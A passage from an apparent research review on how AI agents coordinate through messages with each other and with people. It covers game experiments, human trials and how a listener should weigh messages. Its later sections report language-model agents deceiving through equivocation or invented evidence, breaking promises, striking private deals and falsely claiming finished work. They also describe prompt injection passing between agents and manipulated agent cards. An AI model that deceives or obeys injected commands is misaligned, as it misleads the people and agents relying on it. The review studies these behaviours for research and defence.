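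Successful agents also questioned their partners' mistakes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, Grok-3-mini restated what both maps showed, and Gemini corrected itself. Two copies of the same model were less likely to disagree than two different models, which isn't always an advantage, since both copies may misread a map the same way.

The best evidence that the opening matters comes from changing who speaks first. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 together when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When GPT-4.1-mini began, o3 partly copied its style, asking about nearby cells instead of sharing its whole map. Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the first message before a second copy of the weaker model replaced it. That one message substantially improved the result, although o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have given away the route. When o3 instead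 joined after two weak models had started badly, it helped less the longer they had been talking.

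## Testing with people: what has been measured

All the partners in the maze experiment were programs. People type slowly, forget rules and change how they play, so an agent that works with unfamiliar programs may still fail with a person. Sarkar and colleagues write that natural language allows zero-shot coordination with humans, but they tested their Among Us crewmates only with and against other programs.

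In some experiments with people, participants read a convention before playing or exchanged messages with an agent during the game. In others, they learned a code that machines had invented. Several agents have also cooperated well with people without using words. These agents are an important comparison because messages take time to write and read.

### Telling people the convention in advance

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, present instructRL, a method that trains an agent to play according to an English instruction before it meets a human partner. The partner can then read the same instruction.

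They first tried it on a small game. Alice can see which of five balls are worth +1 and which are worth −1, but Bob can't. She says a number from 1 to 5, and he either takes a ball or quits. Any ball he takes goes back on the table and is worth −1 from then on. Many rules linking her numbers to his choices give a perfect score, and ordinary training settled on different arbitrary ones in different runs. With the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten runs arrived at a rule a person would find natural, in which Bob took the ball Alice named and quit when she repeated a number.

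The language model doesn't play the game. It only gives a rough opinion of each possible action during training. In Hanabi, a program describes the partner's last move in English and asks the model, for each action, whether the agent should take it under the instruction. The action gets a score of 1 if "yes" is the likelier answer and 0 otherwise. The program converts these scores into probabilities, p_LLM, and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

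Q(τ, a) + λ · log p_LLM(a | τ)

where Q is the expected future reward and λ sets how much the instruction counts. In the version that people played with, log p_LLM is exactly 1 higher for an action the model approved than for one it rejected, so approval is worth a bonus of λ. This weight started at 0.15 and halved at intervals until it was about 0.01. A bonus that small rarely outweighs a clearly better move, but it can decide between two conventions that work equally well. The language model therefore doesn't need to be good at the game. In the game with the balls, it could not work out when Bob should quit, and the agent learned this from the reward.

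Hu and Sadigh trained one Hanabi agent with an instruction to treat colour hints as the signal to play a card, and another with an instruction to treat number hints that way. People commonly use both conventions. Both agents started from an off-belief learning policy, which had no conventions. Playing with copies of themselves, they scored 23.78 and 23.92 out of 25, compared with 23.96 for an agent trained the same way without an instruction, so the instructions lowered their scores very little.

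Ten people then played one game with each of three partners, in random order.

| Partner | Average score (± standard error) | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction not shown to the person | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

A team that makes three mistakes loses the game and scores zero, which explains most of the difference. In the games people didn't lose, the average scores were about 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8. Reading the instruction probably helped mainly by stopping people from misinterpreting hints and playing the wrong cards.

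People did better with an instructed agent than with the ordinary one only if they had seen the instruction. Training with language therefore helped by giving the agent a strategy simple enough to describe to people in a couple of sentences. Hu and Sadigh did not test whether people would have done as well after reading a description of the ordinary agent's habits, which would have been more complicated because that agent used both types of hint to mean "play".

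The study is very small, and each person played only one game per partner. Some people had read one agent's instruction before they met the other agent, and may have guessed that the second agent used the opposite rule. If so, the benefit of reading the instruction could be larger than the table suggests.

The agents also can't take a new instruction just before a game, so each new convention currently requires another training run. When Hu and Sadigh added an instruction to an agent that had finished training, its score with the matching instructed agent rose only from 21.86 to 22.04 for colour and from 21.13 to 21.30 for number.

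### Messages during play

Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, had people play a maze game with an agent while exchanging messages. The two players take turns moving a single piece through a 9 × 9 maze to a treasure that only one of them can see. Each player sees a different set of walls and is blocked only by those, so to do well, each has to make the moves that the other can't.

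The agent combines a language model, GPT-3.5, with a planner. The model sorts each message from the person into one of nine intents: right, up, left, down, stay, accept, reject, question, or no message. The planner starts by assuming that the person can move in any direction. If the agent asks the person to go right and the person replies "I can't, there's a wall", the model labels the reply as a rejection. The planner then records that the person can't move right from that cell and leaves that move out of later plans. When the planner rates two moves equally, it chooses the one the person asked for.

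Chen and colleagues recruited 150 people, each of whom played up to five rounds with another person, the messaging agent, or a mute agent that used the same planner. Teams with the messaging agent needed fewer turns than teams with the mute agent in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant. But the test treated 630 rounds as independent observations even though the same teams played several of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance implies.

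Pairs of people were more efficient than either kind of mixed team. Their advantage was clearest in the fifth round, where a long wall blocked one player's way to the treasure and the team had to plan several moves ahead. In that round the messaging agent did slightly worse than the mute one. Its messages could express only one step at a time, so it couldn't propose a route around the wall.

The experiment is good evidence that exchanging information helps, but it doesn't show that people need free language to exchange it. Apart from questions, which GPT-3.5 answered in its own words, the agent reduced everything a person wrote to a label. People could have conveyed most of the same content by pressing buttons, with no risk of being misread. GPT-3.5 chose the right label only 74% of the time on a test set of conversations between people. A current model should do better, but the planner would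 still receive only the label.

A language model may also be too slow to interpret messages in tasks such as driving. Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues propose a faster method in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Before training, a language model writes many phrasings of the messages an agent might receive. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, which a second network compresses to two numbers for one task and 32 for another. A small, fast policy then learns to act on the compressed message and its own observations.

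Messages raised this policy's average reward from −7.40 to −3.36 in a landing game with invisible danger zones, and from 13.98 to 18.17 in a game about merging traffic. The gains were 0.47 and 0.31 standard deviations, and the policy also worked with wordings that were not in its training. But the sender was a simple program that always gave correct information, and no people took part. The experiment doesn't show how well the policy would work with messages from people, who would leave things out, make mistakes and send messages too late.

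Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, is the best-known agent to have talked with people in a complex game. It played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league, scored more than double the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Both persuasive messages and good moves can help a player win, and the league results don't separate the effect of Cicero's messages from that of its moves.

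In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero usually won, but it had difficulty with persuasion and deception, and they concluded that it relied mainly on strategy. Cicero's results are therefore weak evidence that an agent's messages help people coordinate with it. Diplomacy is also competitive, so even a persuasive Cicero would not have shown that language helps a team with a shared reward.

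### Learning the machine's tokens

Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, had people learn a code that machines had invented. In their first experiment, a lost child sends a token to show where it is on a 9 × 9 grid, and a parent has 20 steps to find it. Agents that had trained together used nine tokens, each for a different patch of the grid. Tokens close together in the code usually referred to places close together on the grid, and the screen layout preserved this pattern. A comparison group saw tokens in the same screen positions, but with their meanings shuffled.

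Karten and colleagues kept data from 76 of the 106 people they recruited. Each person played 20 games as the child and 20 as the parent, always with an agent in the other role. Teams needed 12.74 steps on average with the structured tokens and 13.64 with the shuffled ones. The structure helped when the person was the child and had to choose a token, lowering the average from 14.54 steps to 13.09, but it made no significant difference when the person was the parent. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent keeps exploring after receiving an unhelpful token, whereas the trained agent does not.

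People chose tokens faster with practice, especially in the structured group, but the teams did not clearly need fewer steps in later games. The benefit was also measured against a code that people had to memorise one token at a time. Including tokens labelled in English would have made the comparison more useful, since most people would understand "top left" without practice.

The second experiment tested how often agents should send messages. In it, 126 people each drove a car through a junction among five to nine agent-driven cars they couldn't see. The interface translated the agents' messages into warning triangles on a map, so people didn't have to learn the code.

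| How often agents could send messages | Trips without a collision | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 74.6% | 1.12 seconds |
| About half the steps | 80.1% | 0.98 seconds |
| About 30% of steps | 79.1% | 1.16 seconds |

Too many messages evidently made the task harder for people, even when the messages were easy to read. This may also have been a problem in the shared maze, where the agent sent an average of 17.6 messages per round and its human partner sent 9.2. When two people played together, each sent about 7.3.

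### Agents that use no words

A mute agent can be a weak opponent for a messaging agent if it was not designed to work with unfamiliar people. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, describe a stronger one called TALENTS, which identifies its partner's strategy by watching. It first sorts recorded games between agents into groups with similar strategies. During a new game, it uses each group to predict the partner's next action, then updates the group's weight w by

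w ← w · exp(−η · error)

where η sets how quickly the weights change. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and then shares a small fraction of the total equally among all the groups. If there are four groups and it shares 5%, no group's weight can fall below 0.0125, so TALENTS can still recognise a strategy if the partner switches to it later. In tests with machine partners that changed strategy halfway through, a version without this sharing step failed to adapt.

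Li and colleagues tested TALENTS with people in a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. Each person played three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two agents, and people also rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the simpler of the two. They collected data from 119 people, but their reported statistics suggest that the score comparison included only about 86.

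Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, prepare an agent to work with strangers by training it with more varied partners. They penalise some partners for being in or near certain states, such as particular positions in an Overcooked kitchen, so that these partners learn other ways to do the task. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself. In a test with 40 people, it had the highest score in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth cooperation.

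These results set a high standard for language in tasks where people can see what their partner is doing. But both cooks in Kang and colleagues' experiment could see the whole kitchen, so neither had private facts to share. Someone who watches their partner fetch an onion may be able to infer the partner's plan, but is unlikely to learn about a wall that only the partner can see.

Hanabi is a better test because players can't see their own cards. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used records of human games to model players at different skill levels, then trained an agent to play well with those models. Training used the same formula as instructRL, but with a policy that imitates people in place of the language model's output. The instruction in instructRL therefore serves a similar purpose to a large collection of human games.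 At test time, the agent also searches ahead to avoid serious mistakes in situations its training did not cover.

In large experiments with real players, this agent outperformed human experts when each played with strangers of varying ability, without warm-up games. With expert partners, it also did better than an agent trained only to respond to an imitation of human play. People and agents can share hidden facts without free language, at least when the agent has learned how people use a small set of hints. Most tasks have no comparable record of people playing together, so instructions or conversation could be more practical there.

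### What stand-ins for people can show

Because testing with people is slow and expensive, researchers often use programs in their place. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built four such programs, which they call human proxies, for Hanabi. They first trained networks to imitate moves from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. Trained by imitation alone, the networks often failed in situations that were rare in the data. They scored zero in about 71% of three-player games with copies of themselves.

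The second stage was reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. This reduced the share of three-player games that scored zero to 0.27%. The proxies still played much like the people in the data. In two-player games, they predicted 63% of held-out human moves, down from 66% and 71% for the two imitation networks. When hints were available, the proxies gave them about as often as people did.

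The proxies let every research team test its agents with the same partners, and 1,000 games are enough to average out most of the luck. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server, require teams to register each evaluation beforehand, and allow only one attempt, to prevent teams from training against them. The table gives some of the two-player results.

| Agent | Average score with the proxies |
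|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 |
| Agent trained to respond to an imitation policy | 19.41 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told the conventions | 5.43 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, had not been trained for Hanabi. It played with and without a description of the human players' conventions in its prompt, whereas in instructRL the people read about the agent's convention. The description raised its two-player score but barely changed its three-player score, which was 14.38 without it and 14.62 with it. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games under each condition, and its median two-player score was zero in both, so the two-player gain came from a minority of games.

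The proxies are useful for detecting agents whose conventions clash with those of experienced players. They are less informative about beginners, because all the games came from one community that follows a shared set of strategies. Two-player games in the sample that Dizdarević and colleagues released averaged 23.4 points, while people in the instructRL study lost half of their games with the ordinary agent. The proxies react to what has happened in the current game, but they don't learn from one game to the next as a person would. They also can't read or write messages, so researchers can't use them to test free language. Dizdarević and colleagues leave direct comparisons between the proxies and people to future work.

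Language models can exchange messages, so the LangGround experiments used GPT-4 in place of people. Such models are useful for checking whether an agent can handle unfamiliar wording and whether its messages make sense outside its own team. But a model can read a long message almost instantly and doesn't get tired or frustrated, so it can't show whether people would put up with 18 messages per round. Jones and colleagues also found that mixed pairs of people and models did not work as well together as pairs of the same kind, which is another reason for caution. Before relying on a stand-in, researchers should check that tests with it rank agents in the same order as tests with people.

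### A decisive trial

None of the human experiments described here compares free language with both a fixed menu of messages and a convention that people read in advance. A trial could make this comparison by randomly assigning people to four groups and having them play the shared maze, where each player has information the other needs.

| Group | What people learn before playing | Communication during play |
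|---|---|---|
| No messages | The rules | None, apart from moves |
| Stated convention | The rules and what the agent's moves mean | None, apart from moves |
| Fixed menu | The rules | Buttons such as "go left" and "there's a wall" |
| Free language | The rules | Any text |

The convention could be that the agent stays still for one turn when a wall blocks its way and it needs the person to move the piece. The agent should follow this rule in the first group too, so that only the description differs between the first two groups. All four groups should use the same planner. In the free-language group, the planner should receive more than a one-step label, so that a person can suggest a complete route. Some mazes should require a complete route, because free language is most likely to have an advantage over buttons in those mazes.

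The main outcome should be performance in the first maze, since performance in later ones also depends on how well people learn. The researchers should record time as well as turns, because people might save a few turns by typing but take much longer overall. If the agents have been trained, each group should play with agents from several training runs, as in Kang and colleagues' study. Otherwise, one unusually good or bad agent could decide the result.

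The instructRL results roughly indicate how many people the trial needs. Multiplying the standard errors by √10 gives standard deviations of 6.9 for people who had read the instruction and 10.2 for those who had not, or about 8.7 combined. The average scores differed by 10.9, which is 1.25 standard deviations. This calculation treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people, because the paper doesn't report how much each person's score changed.

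Small studies that find large effects often overestimate them, so it would be sensible to plan for half this effect, or d = 0.63. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 40

The four groups would need about 160 people in total. Correcting for three planned comparisons raises this to about 54 per group, or 216 in total. The estimate is rough because Hanabi scores are either zero or fairly high. If the trial used Hanabi and counted only lost games, it would need about 60 people per group to detect a fall in losses from 60% to 35%.

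Having each person play several mazes would reduce the effect of luck. If the correlation between one person's scores in different mazes is 0.3, averaging four mazes reduces the variance to (1 + 3 × 0.3)/4 = 0.475 of its value for one maze, so about 19 people per group would be enough for a single comparison. But the average would mix the first meeting with later practice, so a trial of zero-shot coordination would still need about 40 per group.

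The difference between free language and a good menu could be much smaller than the effect of reading a convention. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per group. With 40 per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.44 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so equal average scores would rule out a large advantage for free language but not a modest one.

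## Deciding whether to believe a message

In most of the experiments with people, the agent had no reason to mislead its partner. An agent that meets a stranger can't assume the same of the stranger, and even a well-meaning partner can be wrong. Trained crewmates in Among Us invented evidence, and coding agents promised work that they didn't do. A listener therefore has to decide how much to change its beliefs in response to each message.

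Suppose a message arrives under Blue's name, accusing Green of a murder. Four questions matter:

- Who sent this? Another player may have written it in Blue's name, or Blue may be repeating someone else's claim.
- Did the sender know? Blue may have seen the murder, or may only be guessing.
- Does the sender want me to know? Blue may be guilty, or may want Green out of the game for another reason.
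- Did I understand? "Green did it" may refer to the murder or to a task in the same room.

### How much one accusation should count

Suppose that one of Blue, Green, Red and Yellow is guilty, and an innocent fifth player suspects each of them equally. Blue accuses Green. The fifth player assumes that an innocent Blue would name the culprit 70% of the time and each of the other two suspects 15% of the time, while a guilty Blue would name each of the other three equally often.

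To apply Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies its suspicion of each player by the chance that Blue would accuse Green if that player were guilty. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

| Possible culprit | Suspicion before | Chance that Blue accuses Green | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 25% | 70% | 52.5% |
| Blue | 25% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Red | 25% | 15% | 11.25% |
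| Yellow | 25% | 15% | 11.25% |

Blue's accusation roughly doubles the probability that Green is guilty. It doesn't change the probability that Blue is guilty, because a guilty Blue accuses Green one time in three, and an honest Blue does so equally often on average across the three possible culprits. Other assumptions about Blue give very different results.

| Change to the example | Suspicion of Green | Suspicion of Blue |
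|---|---|---|
| An honest Blue saw nothing and names someone at random | 25% | 25% |
| Blue wants Green ejected and accuses Green whoever is guilty | 25% | 25% |
| A guilty Blue always accuses Green | 35% | 50% |
| The listener already thought Blue was 60% likely to be guilty | 28%, up from 13.3% | 60% |
| There is a 20% chance that the listener heard a random name | 47% | 25% |
| Red also accuses Green, from separate and equally good evidence | 80% | 8% |

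The listener should ignore Blue's accusation of Green if Blue was equally likely to make it whoever was guilty. This is true when Blue has no evidence, and also when Blue has excellent evidence but would accuse Green whatever it showed. If the culprit forged the message in Blue's name, the accusation clears Green, because a guilty Green would be unlikely to accuse itself.

Red's accusation raises the figure to 80% only because Red reached it independently. If Red is repeating Blue, the right figure is still 52.5%, and a listener that counts the two accusations as independent will be far too confident.

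### What a biased sender can still convey

So far, the listener has assumed how a guilty Blue behaves. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what a sender would choose to say when its interests differ from the listener's and the message itself doesn't affect either side's payoff. It shows that the further their interests diverge, the less such a message can convey.

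Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use a simple version of this model. Only the sender sees the state ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener then chooses an action a, and the payoffs are

listener: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)²

The listener wants a to equal ω, while the sender wants a to equal ω + b, where b is the sender's bias. For example, a contractor's agent might advise a customer's agent on ω, the share of a budget that a job needs.

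Suppose b is 0.12. If the customer believed exact figures, the contractor would add 0.12 to each one. A customer who expected this would subtract 0.12, which would give the contractor a reason to add more, so exact figures can't remain credible. Rough figures can be credible if the contractor says "small" when ω is below 0.26 and "large" otherwise, and the customer spends the midpoint of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. For a job of exactly 0.26, the contractor would like the customer to spend 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. It prefers the lower amount for any smaller job and the higher amount for any larger one, so it never gains by lying.

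With more than two ranges, each must be longer than the one below it by 4b. This limits how many fit between 0 and 1.

| Sender's bias b | Most ranges a message can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so the message conveys nothing |

*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the original proof, but the theorem still holds. Shared interests don't guarantee useful communication. If the listener ignores every message, the sender loses nothing by babbling, and agents can fall into this deadlock at the start of training.

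Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role and told them the state, the bias and the payoffs. The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. They usually sent the state plus their bias, so with a bias of 0.12 they would report a state of 0.50 as 0.62. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory allows, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, while the four models without extended reasoning never did.

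This is only weak evidence that models are honest, because being vague would not have benefited them. The simulated listener had learned from earlier messages how the sender exaggerated and could subtract the bias. A listener meeting a stranger doesn't know the bias. If it takes 0.62 literally, it overspends by 0.12, and if it guesses a bias of 0.04, it still overspends by 0.08.

### Misleading without lying

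When interests are directly opposed, language models can mislead one another while saying very little that is false. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us, 100 in each of 11 setups. All the players used Llama 3.2, and each meeting had three rounds of discussion before the vote.

Another model, Gemini, labelled what the players said. Of the statements it classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal wording. Milkowski and Weninger's example is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened". Only 2.2% were false, 0.7% withheld a relevant fact, and the rest were incomplete or unclear. The figure for withheld facts is probably too low, because a classifier can't easily detect what a speaker left out.

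A listener that looks only for false statements would therefore miss most of the deception. Vagueness isn't a reliable sign of guilt either, since an innocent player who saw nothing also has little definite to say. Most of what players say in these games can't be true or false. Gemini classed 98% of statements as directives, such as a suggestion to check a particular room next.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (correlation 0.56). Milkowski and Weninger see this as a response to growing suspicion, but games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, and so more talk. No type of deception predicted which side won. These results come from one model, which is weak by current standards. They also rely on machine-made labels, which agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 50 statements.

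To measure directly whether deception worked, Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, asked players for their suspicions before and after each discussion. The study covered 21 models and 8,718 games. When each model played against copies of itself, the impostors were on average more suspected after a discussion than before it, and this held for every model. However, the simulator gave listeners unusual help by checking claims about locations against its own logs and marking contradictions in their prompts.

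In games between different models, impostors' win-based ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with how well they reduced suspicion, compared with 0.47 for a score that combined kills and survival. *Among us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), an earlier comparison of 18 models, found that models trained by reinforcement learning were better at producing deception than at detecting it. This finding should be treated with caution because it is based on Elo ratings, which depend on who wins.

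Accomplices make it harder for a listener to decide whom to believe. In Mirakhor's games between copies, crews of four won 93.5% of the time against one impostor and 45.6% against two. Mirakhor attributes the drop to impostors covering for each other. The rules must explain part of it too, since impostors win when they equal the crew in number. Against a crew of four, one impostor needs three kills, while two impostors need only two between them. Still, if two players may be working together, their matching accusations can't count as separate evidence.

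### Public promises and private deals

Most partnerships fall between full cooperation and open conflict. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a game that mixes the two. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and choose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the agents split it equally. Each contributed token adds 1.6 tokens to the pool but returns only 0.32 to the agent that gave it, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each agent earns more by keeping its own tokens.

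The table gives the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything at all. Each group consisted of copies of one model.

| Messages allowed | Average of six models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 | Qwen Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 55.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Private only | 70% | 31.5% | 77.5% | 15.5% |
| Public only | 92% | 99.5% | 95% | 55.5% |
| Both | 92% | 93% | 95% | 62% |

Public messages raised cooperation much more than private ones did. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages create norms for the whole group, while private ones encourage side deals that nobody can enforce. Gemini cooperated less with private messages than with none, but the size of this effect is uncertain. In another experiment with the same silent game, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time, and the difference between the two silent results is larger than the apparent drop. Seyedin and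 colleagues ran only five trials of each setup and gave no estimates of variation.

Speaking in public didn't make every agent honest. Qwen broke 33.5% of its promises when it could send only public messages, and 20.3% when it could also send private ones.

Some versions of the game added an elected manager who could punish or reward the other agents. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their promises when everyone could see the punishments, and 2.0% to 4.3% of them when the punished agent didn't know who had punished it or why. Qwen broke about 21% in both cases. Agents also privately offered rewards for votes, and they kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end.

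### Teammates who are wrong

A teammate who wants the right answer can still persuade others of a wrong one. To measure this influence, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, first checked how often agents change their answers without it. They gave groups of five GPT-4o agents questions on which the agents disagreed. In 37% of cases, an agent changed its answer on a second attempt without seeing anyone else's. In 29.3% of the remaining cases, the agent switched to a teammate's answer after seeing the others' positions.

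Some of these switches were improvements. When at least one teammate had the right answer, agents were more likely to correct themselves than to adopt an error, after adjusting for how many teammates supported each answer. An intervention that made agents less willing to adopt others' answers blocked both good and bad changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Discussion can also make a group's mistakes harder to notice. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with reflection, in which each agent reconsiders alone. Debate slightly improved accuracy over an initial majority vote, but it raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reflection. Someone who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often after a debate.

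Agents that join a majority may not have been convinced by it. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted teammates all gave the same wrong answer, and the internal states of agents that gave in still represented the fact behind their original answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and 89% when it could not, so keeping an agent's first answer in view may be an easy protection, at least for some models. Incentives seem less useful. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that promising agents a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong, and in many cases increased them.

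A true message can do similar damage. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) tested teams of three different models on medical and cybersecurity questions, each with one true sentence added. After one round of debate, 55 of the 232 teams that had started with the right answer were wrong, while only 11 of the 232 that had started wrong recovered. Fact-checking the added sentences would not have helped, because they were true. The researchers had chosen each sentence because it changed the answer of one team member, GPT-5.6 Luna, so ordinary messages would probably do less harm.

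### Hidden instructions and sender identity

A sender can also use a message to give the listener orders. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text as one sequence, separated only by special markers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the model is likely to follow an instruction wherever it comes from. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, for example by hiding a command in an email that an agent will read.

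Agents usually trust one another's messages without filtering them, so one compromised agent can pass a command on to the rest, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025). One precaution is to specify which agents may message which others. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) includes such limits in its model of a six-agent team that analyses company filings. These limits can keep a stranger from contacting the agent that runs code. But if an attacker hides a command in a filing, the agent that reads the filing may still forward the command through a permitted route.

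Agents from different companies also need a way to identify each other. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that Google released in April 2025. An organisation publishes an "agent card", a file that describes its agent's skills and how to contact it. Another organisation's agent can read the card and decide to hand over a task without a person checking.

A2A lets organisations sign their cards cryptographically but doesn't require it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore describes the protocol's assurance as "a baseline rather than a guarantee". It adds that A2A has no way to attach legal obligations to the person or company behind an agent. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a stricter card, in which a central registry signs

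agent's identifier + public key + maximum permissions

The identifier depends on the agent's developer, its code and where it runs. This would make it harder for one program to pose as another and would set an upper limit on what each agent may do.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards* that a genuine signature doesn't make a card's contents true or safe. The publisher may exaggerate its agent's abilities or include hidden instructions, and an attacker who takes over a legitimate site can replace its card. They searched 36.1 million domains, found 310 public cards, and identified ten ways to manipulate a card. When they tested nine language models on artificial cards, the models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks.

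The best model did better on attacks inserted into real cards, catching 97.0% of them and wrongly flagging 1.7% of harmless cards. Most warnings could still be false alarms. If one card in 100 were malicious, the model would correctly flag 0.97% of all cards and wrongly flag 1.68%, so only about 37% of flagged cards would be malicious.

### What each safeguard misses

Each of the usual safeguards helps with only part of the listener's problem.

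| Safeguard | Question it helps answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | Who sent this? | Whether the sender is right or honest, and where a forwarded claim came from |
| Checking against one's own observations | Did the sender know? | Events the listener didn't see, and true statements that mislead |
| Stated confidence | Did the sender know? | Bluffing and sincere overconfidence |
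| Sender records | Did the sender know, and does it want me to know? | First meetings, changed incentives and invented records |
| Public channels | Does the sender want me to know? | Senders that lie in public, and honest mistakes that spread |

A listener's own observations are the hardest evidence for a sender to manipulate. For example, if Blue accuses Green of a murder but the listener saw Green elsewhere at the time, the listener can reject the accusation whatever Blue's motives are. But messages are most useful when they report something the listener couldn't see, and those are the messages the listener is least able to check.

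Senders can help by keeping what they saw separate from what they heard. Mirakhor's system stored the two separately, and a program rejected statements about rooms the speaker had not visited. With this check, the share of crewmates' statements containing hallucinations fell from 26.3% to 7.8%, and the share presenting hearsay as first-hand observation fell from 2.8% to 0.4%. An ordinary team has no simulator tracking where everyone has been, so agents would need reliable logs of their own.

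Stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the sender is right. In Mirakhor's games between different models, crewmates' stated suspicions matched the actual frequencies to within about two percentage points. But they gave these figures to the experimenters, not to the other players, and an impostor could claim any level of confidence. Training can improve honest senders. For example, training with the speaker-listener trivia game reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted.

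Track records can make cheap talk more credible when agents meet repeatedly. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reliable histories and reputation among the sources of credibility in economic theory. But the listener needs to see the record itself, because a description of it is just another claim. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record swayed language models more than professional status did. The manipulations that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe include an unsupported accuracy figure on an agent card.

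A genuine record can also become out of date when incentives change. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok offered no private deals when the manager's job was unpaid, but all three did when it came with a salary. The other agents could not have predicted this from the three models' earlier behaviour.

None of these safeguards shows whether the listener understood the message. To check, the listener can restate a claim in its own words and ask the sender to confirm it, or ask for a detail that would differ between two possible meanings. These checks work only if the sender wants the listener to understand. Readable text may also carry meanings that an outside reader misses.
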